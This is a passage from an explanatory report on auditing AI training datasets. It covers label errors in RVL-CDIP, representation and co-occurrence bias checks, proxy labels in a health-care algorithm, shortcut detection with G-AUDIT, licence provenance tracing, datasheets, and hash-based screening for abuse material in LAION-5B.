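| AlexNet | image | 89.3 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| DiT | image | 92.8 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| BERT | text | 92.3 | 93.4 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 | image, text and layout | 94.8 | 96.5 | 83.7 | 96.1 |

On RVL-CDIP itself, the 13 models gained only 0.9 to 2.9 points, because correcting labels raises the score while removing duplicates lowers it. The gains on other documents were often much larger, so much of the harm from the wrong labels had not shown up in scores on the original benchmark.

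There are reasons for caution about those larger gains. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's improvement from corrected labels came from handwritten pages, of which it recognised at most 31% before and 93% afterwards. The same research group also chose and labelled the other documents, using the criteria behind the corrected labels, so a retrained model had the advantage of learning the definitions it would be tested on. The group included only clear-cut examples, which limits this problem. In a related comparison, models trained on corrected labels became more confident even about documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories.

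Even so, this is good evidence for starting audits from a list of known flaws, since fixing the flaws made models noticeably better. The repairs also had a larger effect than many of the advances researchers had measured on the benchmark. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by 0.2 to 0.8 points, while switching the software that reads text from the scans changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

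### Why software missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach tested whether confident learning could have saved the volunteers two years. They ran it on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models, and compared the results with the human review.

| | Confident learning | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are wrong or unsure | 2.0% to 6.0% | 11.8% |
| Share of those labels found | 10.5% to 22.8% | the standard for comparison |
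| Share of suspects that were wrong or unsure | 39.7% to 57.1% | the standard for comparison |

The method failed because it checks labels using a model trained on those same labels. This works when mistakes are scattered, because correct examples far outnumber them. But suppose an archive's staff labelled nine out of ten faxed memos "letter". A model trained on those labels would give a new faxed memo about a 90% chance of being a letter, so the method would accept the nine wrong labels and flag the correct one. Out-of-sample predictions don't help, since the same error occurs throughout the dataset.

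This seems to be what happened with RVL-CDIP. Reviewers had found a better category for 1,166 of the test pages. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, gave the original, wrong label for 76% of these pages and the corrected one for 16%. A simple model based on word counts did better, giving the wrong label for 57% and the corrected one for 35%. LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate of the eleven models when scored against the original labels, and confident learning caught the fewest errors when it used LayoutLMv3's predictions.

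The stamped codes made this problem worse. Erasing them lowered the image models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on test pages that had no single clear category, compared with 2 to 4 points on the rest. When a page's content didn't support its label, the models had apparently used the code to predict the label anyway.

Confident learning did hardly any better on the pages that had a correct category, finding 11% to 26% of the wrong labels. Its low detection rate therefore isn't explained just by the many pages that fit no category, which break the method's assumption that every item has a true label. Larson and Leach acknowledge that their conclusion rests on one dataset, but the expert review of ImageNet points the same way, with about three-quarters of the errors missed.

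The method is still useful for deciding where to look. Around half of the pages it flagged in RVL-CDIP had something wrong with them, compared with about one in eight pages overall, so a reviewer who follows its list will find errors three to five times faster than one who reads at random. But it can't certify that a dataset is clean, because a low error estimate may mean either that there are few errors or that the errors are consistent enough for the model to have learned them. An auditor can find out which by reading a random sample.

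A model that never trained on the dataset would avoid the circularity, but it would make its own errors. The best such model in the audit labeled only 78.5% of the test pages correctly, even when scored against the corrected labels. If used to check labels, it would wrongly flag roughly one page in five.

### When competent people disagree

Some labels can be checked against a fact. For example, a company can compare the hiring labels on its old CVs with its payroll, though whether being hired is a good measure of ability is a separate problem. Other labels depend on a rule. Suppose a manager sends a colleague in the same office a page that has a letterhead and begins "Dear Tom". By the audit's criteria, a letter typically has a letterhead and a "Dear", while a memo is correspondence within an office. The page fits both descriptions, and Larson and Leach describe the boundary as "frequently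 unclear".

They measured how often their reviewers agreed on a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories. The usual measure, kappa, allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers scored 0.74. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, they agreed on 87% of pages, since (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74. Researchers conventionally call this substantial agreement, but the reviewers would still have disagreed on 13% of pages, which is about as many as the audit found errors on. A separate group of annotators scored 0.92 on two related datasets when asked the more factual question of whether a page contained sensitive personal data.

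The 10.5% error rate depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Reviewers moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo". If another team accepted all of those as letters, the error rate for letters would fall from 31% to about 18%, but the rate for the whole dataset would fall only from 10.5% to 9.7%. The overall rate therefore looks fairly robust, but the rate for letters is more sensitive to what counts as a letter. Larson and Leach say that readers should take their rate as relative to the stated criteria, which they publish so that others can disagree with them in detail.

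ImageNet has more of this problem. The experts who reviewed it spent over a minute on each image and looked up unfamiliar classes, but at first they agreed on only 77% of the images and had to settle the rest by discussion. In their final figures, about half of the estimated errors were images for which both the given label and the model's suggestion were correct, such as a photo that shows two objects. These errors come from allowing only one label per photo, so replacing the label wouldn't fix them.

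An alternative is to keep a record of how people disagreed. Researchers have done this for CIFAR-10 by collecting "soft labels", which show how people's answers were divided. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared these with the output of confident learning to see whether software could replace the people. The labels that the software flagged as wrong did not match the ones that people doubted. Developers therefore still have to ask several people about each item to learn which labels are open to dispute. This would take a lot of work, since the RVL-CDIP review took seven people two years even though it didn't collect several people's answers for most pages.

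## Measuring bias and gaps in representation

A dataset can serve some people badly even if every label in it is correct. It might include very few of them, mention them mostly in connection with illness, or record how much money was spent on their care when what matters is how sick they are. These problems aren't visible in any single item, so auditors compare groups. They check who is in the data, what appears alongside mentions of those people, what the labels measure, and whether irrelevant features predict the labels.

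### Who is in the data

The simplest check compares each group's share of a dataset with its share of a reference population. Small differences happen by luck, and the chi-square test measures whether a difference is larger than luck would explain. For each group, the auditor takes the observed count O and the count E that the reference predicts, then adds up the results of

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled the skin type of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. They counted 398 people with lighter skin (types I to III) and 102 with darker skin (types IV to VI). The test below compares these counts with an even split as the reference.

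| Group | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 398 | 250 | 87.6 |
| Darker skin | 102 | 250 | 87.6 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 175.2 |

With two groups, luck alone gives a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so IJB-A clearly fails.

But suppose a company wants to use the benchmark in a country where 80% of people have lighter skin. The expected counts become 400 and 100, the total falls to 0.05, and IJB-A passes easily with the same photos. The formula can't be used to decide which reference is right, so somebody has to choose, usually the auditor or whoever is paying for the audit. A company that chooses after seeing the data can probably find a reference that its dataset passes. It would be safer to fix the reference in advance and publish the reason for it.

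The auditor also needs a good estimate of the population in question, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*. Even then, some differences within a dataset are reasonable. For example, diagnoses may vary with patients' age, but the type of slide scanner used shouldn't.

A large dataset can fail the test over a difference too small to matter. Buolamwini and Gebru built a better-balanced benchmark from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. It has 681 people with lighter skin and 589 with darker skin. Against an even split, its total is 6.7, so it fails too. A dataset of a million people would fail even with a split of 50.1% to 49.9%. Auditors should report the size of the gap as well as the test result.

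Checking one attribute at a time can also hide a gap. About a quarter of the people in IJB-A are women and about a fifth have darker skin, but only 4.4% (22 people) are women with darker skin.

### Letting software do the counting

Labelling a large collection of faces by hand is expensive. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) describe a method that needs people to label only 100 to 1,000 of them. Existing software estimates gender and age, and a new model trained on the labelled faces estimates skin type. They tested the method on 10,000 computer-generated faces and on 1,500 photos from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The skin-type model was right 76% of the time on the generated faces and at most 65% of the time on the CelebA photos.

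To keep these mistakes from causing false alarms, Lafargue and colleagues add noise. If the model is 76% accurate, they replace a random 24% of its answers with values drawn from the reference population. They then run three statistical tests, including chi-square, and repeat the process several times to get a typical result for each test. A group's share fails if at least two of the three tests reject it.

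The results depend heavily on the categories as well as the reference. The company that generated the faces had aimed for almost equal numbers of White, Asian, Hispanic and Black people, following US census categories. But the faces didn't match the world's population by skin type, gender or most age groups. The method can also compare two groups within a dataset, without an outside reference. In CelebA, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

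The added noise makes the audit easier to pass, though. Suppose a classifier with 76% accuracy assigns 460 of 1,000 faces to a group that should make up half. The chi-square total is 6.4, so the dataset fails. Replacing 24% of the answers at random brings the count to about 470 and the total to 3.7, so the dataset passes. Yet the classifier's mistakes had probably hidden part of the gap already. If it errs equally often on both groups, the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the group's true share at about 42%, so the real gap is nearly twice the gap in the classifier's original count.

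Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their method too often finds no difference between two groups. They say they would rather encourage people to use the tool than catch every case. That is a reasonable way to get companies started, but it makes a pass weak evidence of balance.

### What appears alongside whom

A group can be well represented and still appear mostly in unflattering company. To check for this in text, auditors count how often words for the group occur near other words and compare the count with chance. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

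PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of pages that contain the first word, P(y) the share that contain the second, and P(x, y) the share that contain both. Suppose that in a million web pages, 10,000 contain "elderly" and 5,000 contain "dementia". If the words were unrelated, about 50 pages would contain both, and the PMI would be about zero. If 500 contain both, the words occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

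PMI exaggerates associations between rare words. If two misspellings occur once each in the million pages, and both happen to be on the same page, their PMI is about 20. Auditors therefore usually ignore words below some minimum count.

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) looked at how C4, a large collection of English web text, depicts older people. Terms for old age occurred 110,000 times, and the words most associated with them included "dementia" and "degeneration". The associated topics included medical conditions, assisted living and skin care, the last probably because of pages about anti-ageing products.

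It isn't obvious how to handle this association, because dementia is more common in old age and a model that had never seen the two together would be worse at answering medical questions. Nobody has a reference figure for how often the two topics should appear together. The count also doesn't reflect what a sentence means, so a page arguing that most old people don't have dementia raises the score as much as a page that mocks them.

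The framework is for planning such checks on unlabelled text and images. Its three questions are who is in the data, what content is in the data, and how the two are associated. Running every combination would produce more results than anyone could use, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the general questions, such as whether the data depict people at all, before asking how often a particular group appears with violent or sexual content.

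For each check, the team notes the effort required, the tools needed, and whether the check measures the data directly or relies on another model's predictions. Counting pronouns is direct, for example, but estimating age from a photo requires a classifier, which may have its own biases. The team's estimates of effort are for mostly English and Western data, so the same audit in another language would probably take longer.

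Once the team has a result, it can add or remove data, tag undesirable content so that a model learns to recognise it, flag the problem for later testing, or decide not to use the dataset. Díaz and colleagues say the effects of filtering and rebalancing are often still unknown. They expect most teams to use the framework to look for biases that others have already documented, although it can also uncover ones nobody anticipated.

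### What a label stands for

Developers often can't record the thing they care about, so they record something easier. At pymetrics, for instance, random profiles stood in for unsuitable applicants. To check a stand-in, an auditor needs a second measure of the real thing for at least some of the people. The auditor then compares people from different groups who are alike on that second measure:

gap = average label in group A − average label in group B, at the same level of need

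If the gap is far from zero, the label means different things for different groups.

The best-known case is a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less care.

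Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

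Most ordinary checks would have missed this, and finding it required asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. An audit for label errors would have found nothing to correct, because the recorded costs were accurate. A check for race among the inputs would also have found nothing, because the developers had left it out. The tool's cost predictions favoured neither group. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

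To test whether the label caused the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's own patients, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This difference is strong evidence that the label mattered.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who get less care may therefore look healthier than they are. Laboratory results and vital signs help with this problem. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

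The developers' choice of cost as the label was not unusual. The programme was partly meant to save money, and a review of the ten most widely used tools of this kind had also evaluated them by how well they predicted costs. An auditor working from an industry checklist might well have approved the label for that reason.

### Finding shortcuts before training

Even when a label measures what it should, a model can learn to predict it from irrelevant details. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photos from two clinics. One specialises in patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other is a general practice that sees far fewer cancers. The clinics use different cameras, and one of them often places a ruler next to the lesion. A model could score well on these photos by recognising the camera or the ruler, then fail on a photo taken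 with a phone.

G-AUDIT, a tool for detecting bias in medical AI datasets, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The Jerusalem Post reported on it in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. An attribute such as the clinic is a possible shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can detect it in the input. The stamped codes on the RVL-CDIP pages met both conditions.

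Drenkow and colleagues call the first condition utility and measure it as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 photos, and 80% of the lesions at the cancer clinic are malignant but only 20% at the other. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so without knowing the clinic the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28. If the clinic settled the diagnosis completely, its utility would be 1. (G-AUDIT also adjusts its scores for the number of categories.)

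To test the second condition, detectability, the auditor trains a model to guess the attribute from the image. The model makes each guess on an image held out from its training, and the auditor measures how much the guesses reveal about the true value. Whether a lesion is malignant might help predict the clinic, so the auditor trains separate models for malignant and benign lesions.

Drenkow and colleagues ran the test on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images. Both scores normally run from 0 to 1.

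| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A photo's size can indicate which camera or clinic it came from, even though size doesn't cause cancer. The audit model could still predict the original dimensions after software had resized every image to the same square.

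If half the lesions were malignant, a mark on the photo that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05. To test how much such a mark could hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial one to the images, trained models on them, then tested the models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. At the utilities they had found in the real data, AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case, a large drop on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, real shortcuts are harder to detect than the artificial mark and seldom point the wrong way every time.

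*Data AUDIT* (2023), which tested an earlier version of the method, gives some reason to think that the scores predict what models learn. It compared the scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the screening reliably identified planted marks that were almost invisible.

The scores don't settle whether an attribute is a flaw. For example, older people get more skin cancer, so it may be correct for a model to use the patient's age. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about sensitive attributes generally, which can have a causal link with disease. A doctor has to look at the ranking and decide which attributes are flaws.

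A low score for skin colour isn't very reassuring either, because an attribute that hardly varies can't predict much. A dataset made up almost entirely of light-skinned patients would also give skin colour a utility near zero, so the composition check is still necessary.

Another test used medical notes that doctors might have worded in a stigmatising way. Clinical specialty was a better predictor than race or sex for two of the three tasks. But all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that learned to recognise the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

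G-AUDIT's most serious limit is that it can test only attributes that somebody has recorded. The ISIC audit covered image size because the files contained it. To test for rulers, someone would first have to think of them and note which photos have one.

Other tools look for shortcuts inside a trained model, in the numbers it uses to represent each image. *ShortKit-ML* compared twelve such methods on artificial data. Three of them detected a shortcut when there was none, but seven or more never made the same false detection. Requiring seven methods to agree would, however, miss a weak shortcut that only five of the twelve detected.

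### Whether balanced data give equal results

*Gender Shades* measured skewed data and unequal results separately, though it is famous for connecting them. Buolamwini and Gebru used their photos of parliamentarians to test three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. These were the error rates, in per cent.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
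|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Poor photos don't seem to explain the gap. In the South African subset, where the photos were consistent in lighting and pose, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

Skewed *test* data can make a product look more accurate than it is. Microsoft's overall error rate on the balanced benchmark was 6.3%. If the product had the same error rate for each group on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall rate would be about 2.2%, just over a third as high.

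The effect of skewed *training* data is much less certain. None of the three companies described its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer that the data included too few darker-skinned women. That is plausible, but Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, which a simple shortage of dark-skinned faces wouldn't explain.

Later researchers tried training on balanced data. *D3G* (2025) describes how Karkkainen and Joo built FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age, and found that it improved accuracy on new collections with more non-White faces than usual. But the results were still unequal. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared models trained on three collections by measuring the share of women each model correctly recognised as women.

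| Training data | White women recognised | Black women recognised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 83.0% | 55.0% | 28.0 |
| FairFace | 79.2% | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| BalancedFace | 78.5% | 72.1% | 6.4 |

BalancedFace is a newer collection built to fill gaps in the others. Each step narrowed the difference but none removed it, and overall accuracy fell slightly with BalancedFace. The UTKFace model recognised 92.5% of Black men as male, so it had a strong tendency to call Black faces male. With BalancedFace, accuracy was almost the same for Black men and Black women.

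These collections also differ in other ways, such as their size and the sources of their photos. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison on software that detects fake videos of people talking. It used two training sets with the same number of videos and people and the same faking methods, so that only the demographic mix differed. In the skewed set, 65.3% of the people were men, and White people outnumbered Black people by more than three to one. Detectors trained on the balanced set were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups. This is fairly direct evidence that the demographic mix of training data affects both accuracy and those gaps, at least for that task.

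*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) examined software for detecting voice disorders, which worked poorly for younger and older speakers. Retraining it with equal numbers from each group, healthy and unhealthy alike, brought no significant improvement. The method used only existing recordings, so it presumably repeated the same few speakers. This could correct a skewed ratio but couldn't add the variety that a small group lacked.

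A model trained on skewed data can also work equally well for different groups. How well it learns about a group depends partly on the number of examples from that group, and 1% of a billion examples is still ten million. If the same pattern holds for everyone, a minority may need no special treatment. The health tool is a reasonable example, since Black patients were presumably a minority in its national training data and its cost predictions were still about right for them. Adding more Black patients to the data wouldn't have fixed the tool's problem, because the added patients' recorded costs would have been too low as well.

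So a composition audit can suggest which groups to test, but a developer who fixes the shares still has to run the tests.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, but this information often wasn't recorded. In a study of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, only 17% of participants reported their race or ethnicity, according to Carey in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*. The law can make it hard to fill this gap. For instance, EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, though the AI Act makes a limited exception for detecting bias.

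Leaving race out of a model's data often fails to prevent discrimination, though some developers hope it will. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that a record of past offences may reflect biased policing, so some of ethnicity's influence remains after ethnicity itself is removed. The health tool ignored race and was still biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because the hospital had separately asked patients for their race. If the hospital had deleted that information to be fair, nobody could have compared the tool's results by race.

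When records are missing, auditors can ask people to judge from appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and each one covers a wide range of skin tones. But skin type can be hard to judge too, and Lafargue and colleagues merged types III and IV because their annotators could hardly tell them apart. Both teams also labeled everyone as a man or a woman by appearance, which leaves out people who are neither and misclassifies some men and women.

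Guessing which group people belong to also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a product misclassifies 35% of one group and 1% of another equally large group, and the auditor's software assigns people to the right group 76% of the time. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the product's, 24% of the people in each apparent group actually belong to the other. The auditor would measure error rates of about 27% and 9%, so the 34-point gap would look like an 18-point gap. A smaller real gap could easily fall within the margin of error.

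## Tracing where data came from and what they contain

An auditor can look for wrong labels or missing groups using only the dataset. To find out whether anyone had permission to copy the data, the auditor has to check old web pages, papers and terms of use. Provenance is the record of where data came from, under what terms, and how people changed the data. It matters for more than copyright. For example, a photo of an abused child is far more useful to investigators if somebody knows which website it came from.

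### Following a dataset back to its sources

Suppose a company wants to train a customer service chatbot on 50,000 questions and answers from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. The dataset's page lists an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. An auditor could check the licence in five steps.

1. Identify the dataset. The auditor collects its other names and pages, such as a paper and a code repository on GitHub, because each may give different terms.
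2. Follow it back. The 50,000 pairs turn out to combine two older datasets. Volunteers wrote one of them, and somebody generated the other with ChatGPT.
3. Find the original terms. The volunteers allowed any use of their answers. OpenAI's terms forbid people to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.
4. Compare those terms with the hosting page. The MIT licence turns out to cover only a short program that the author published alongside the data.
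5. Record the gaps. The auditor notes that the page omits OpenAI's restriction and that nobody ever chose a licence for the combined data.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) used roughly this procedure on 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections of post-training data. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, and took the strictest if a dataset had several. They then compared their results with three websites that list datasets.

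| Website | No licence stated | Same category as the auditors found | Category too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The licence information on the websites differed from the auditors' findings for about half of the datasets. In three-quarters of the mismatches on Hugging Face, the site gave no licence but the auditors found one. Cautious developers may therefore avoid data they could have used.

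The wrong labels are more worrying. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the auditors could confirm this for only 176 (38%). They found no licence for 164, and the other 122 had non-commercial or academic-only terms. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a code licence for a data licence, as in the example above.

Even after this work, about 30% of the datasets had no known licence. The audit also assumed that the people who licensed a dataset had the right to do so, which isn't always true. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT licence. An auditor who only compared the licence on the hosting page with the one the creator stated could have found that they matched. The origin of such books later mattered in a court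 case against Anthropic. The judge accepted training on books as fair use, but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

### When the source is stricter than the dataset

A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video. It also recorded the terms of the websites and AI models that had supplied the content, and measured text in tokens (pieces of words) and speech and video in hours.

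| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction at its source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence is looser than its source's terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

According to the paper's summary, under 33% of datasets have restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content comes from restricted sources, although the figure for speech is slightly below 80%. Much of the restricted text came from AI models whose owners forbid competitors to train on the models' output. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to collect videos automatically, even if the uploader chose a permissive licence.

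These figures probably overstate how much content is off limits. A dataset with one restricted source seems to count as entirely restricted, even if its other sources are free to use. A website's terms also may not bind someone who never agreed to them and got the data third-hand. Longpre and colleagues leave that question open but argue that developers should at least be able to see the terms and decide how much risk to take.

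### How a restriction gets lost

Some dataset creators choose a "share-alike" licence, which requires anything made from the data to carry the same terms. The developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model, listed 21 training datasets, of which three had share-alike terms and nine had no licence. They released the model under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence. Programmers have since built the model into 1,656 applications on GitHub. A programmer who reads the model's licence sees only "Apache-2.0" and has no obvious reason to look up the 21 datasets.

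Jewitt and colleagues, who describe this case, traced 232,270 such chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Share-alike terms were present at the start of 15,678 chains and at the end of only 739, or 4.7%. Permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time, but developers who replace a stricter licence usually choose a permissive one, so the terms can be permissive at both ends of a chain without anyone having checked the source.

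Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so nobody knows whether the other chains are better or worse. Models often carry a definite licence even though some of their training data had none, but a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of these cases. Clarifying the terms of a few very popular datasets, such as ImageNet, would therefore help thousands of applications.

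Losing track of a dataset's restrictions doesn't necessarily lead to breaking the law, because the dataset's terms may not apply to a model trained on it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found developers asking on public forums whether such terms apply. A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, replied that a trained model "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but that there was no official answer.

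Permissive licences have conditions too, such as including the full text of the licence. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets they checked lacked this text. This could matter in a lawsuit, but it is a much smaller fault than a wrong licence, since the owner can fix it by adding a file.

Tracing all of this by hand is slow, and Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to do it for 83 popular post-training datasets. The agents read each dataset's documentation, paper and blog posts, then listed the datasets used to make it, with evidence and a confidence score for each. The software merged different names for the same dataset and discarded any listed source that was newer than the dataset itself. It then repeated the process for every source it had found,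 and people reviewed the doubtful links.

The result was a family tree of 430 datasets. It showed, for example, that Caco-1.3M had inherited about 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, from older datasets. The creators of Caco-1.3M had not added the benchmark themselves, so developers who train on their data may not realise that Omni-Math is no longer a fair test of their models. The agents can't find source datasets that no document mentions.

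### What datasheets leave to trust

Dataset creators can make tracing easier by publishing a datasheet, a document that answers a standard set of questions about the dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format, which covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what uses they intend, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Some of this information, such as which pages a filter dropped, is almost impossible to recover later from the data alone.

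Datasheets are fairly common in academic work. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found datasheets in 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The true shares may be higher, because some creators publish the datasheet elsewhere.

But creators fill in their own datasheets, and usually nobody checks the answers. When asked whether one large dataset scraped from the web might include confidential information, its creators wrote that they had assumed anything on the open web was there to be shared, but that some of it might be confidential anyway. An auditor can learn from this answer only that nobody looked for confidential information in the dataset.

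Other documents are often vague in the same way. More than half of the papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed used data from other organisations or websites. These papers often described the data as "collected" or "exported" without making clear whether the researchers had downloaded a finished file or scraped web pages and cleaned up the results. Of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, 13 didn't name the platform, so a reader can't look into the working conditions. Wu and colleagues couldn't find a licence anywhere for 36 papers.

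Documentation is also thin for sound recordings. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed hundreds of datasets of music, speech and other sounds, and found that researchers rely heavily on a few of them. It then examined the contents of nine and found bias against women, stereotypes about marginalised groups and a significant amount of copyrighted work. The paper also provides an extended datasheet for audio. Dataset creators who use it will answer more questions, but someone will still have to listen to the recordings to check the answers.

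### Matching images against fingerprints

The best-established way to search images for child sexual abuse is to compare fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints from images they have already identified as abuse. An auditor computes the fingerprint of every image in a dataset and looks for matches, so nobody has to view the images again.

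A cryptographic fingerprint identifies an exact file. It almost never matches the wrong image, but it changes completely if somebody crops or resizes the picture. A perceptual fingerprint tolerates small changes. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) outlines how the most widely used version, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, works. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides it into parts and measures each part. Similar images give similar measurements, and the user decides how close two sets must be to count as a match. Microsoft keeps the details secret so that abusers can't learn to evade the system, but this also stops independent auditors from checking how well it works.

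A loose threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Amazon chose a loose threshold when it scanned its AI training data for child sexual abuse material in 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, received more than a million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon. Amazon said its threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives".

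The loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning data. Amazon removed the matches before training, and a model loses very little if a few thousand innocent photos are removed as well. But the reports were useless to investigators. Amazon had obtained the data from outside sources and said it had no useful details about where the data originated. Google and OpenAI also reported suspected material from their training data. The clearinghouse received only a handful of reports from companies other than Amazon, but those included enough detail for the police to act on.

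The reports also misled the public. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that journalists and politicians had taken 380,000 of them, from the first half of 2025, as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and the clearinghouse told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports didn't include the file or its fingerprint.

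### LAION-5B and its cleaned re-release

LAION-5B was an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The nonprofit LAION published it, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. Thiel found the material by combining both kinds of fingerprint with classifiers and a search for images similar to the known ones. LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

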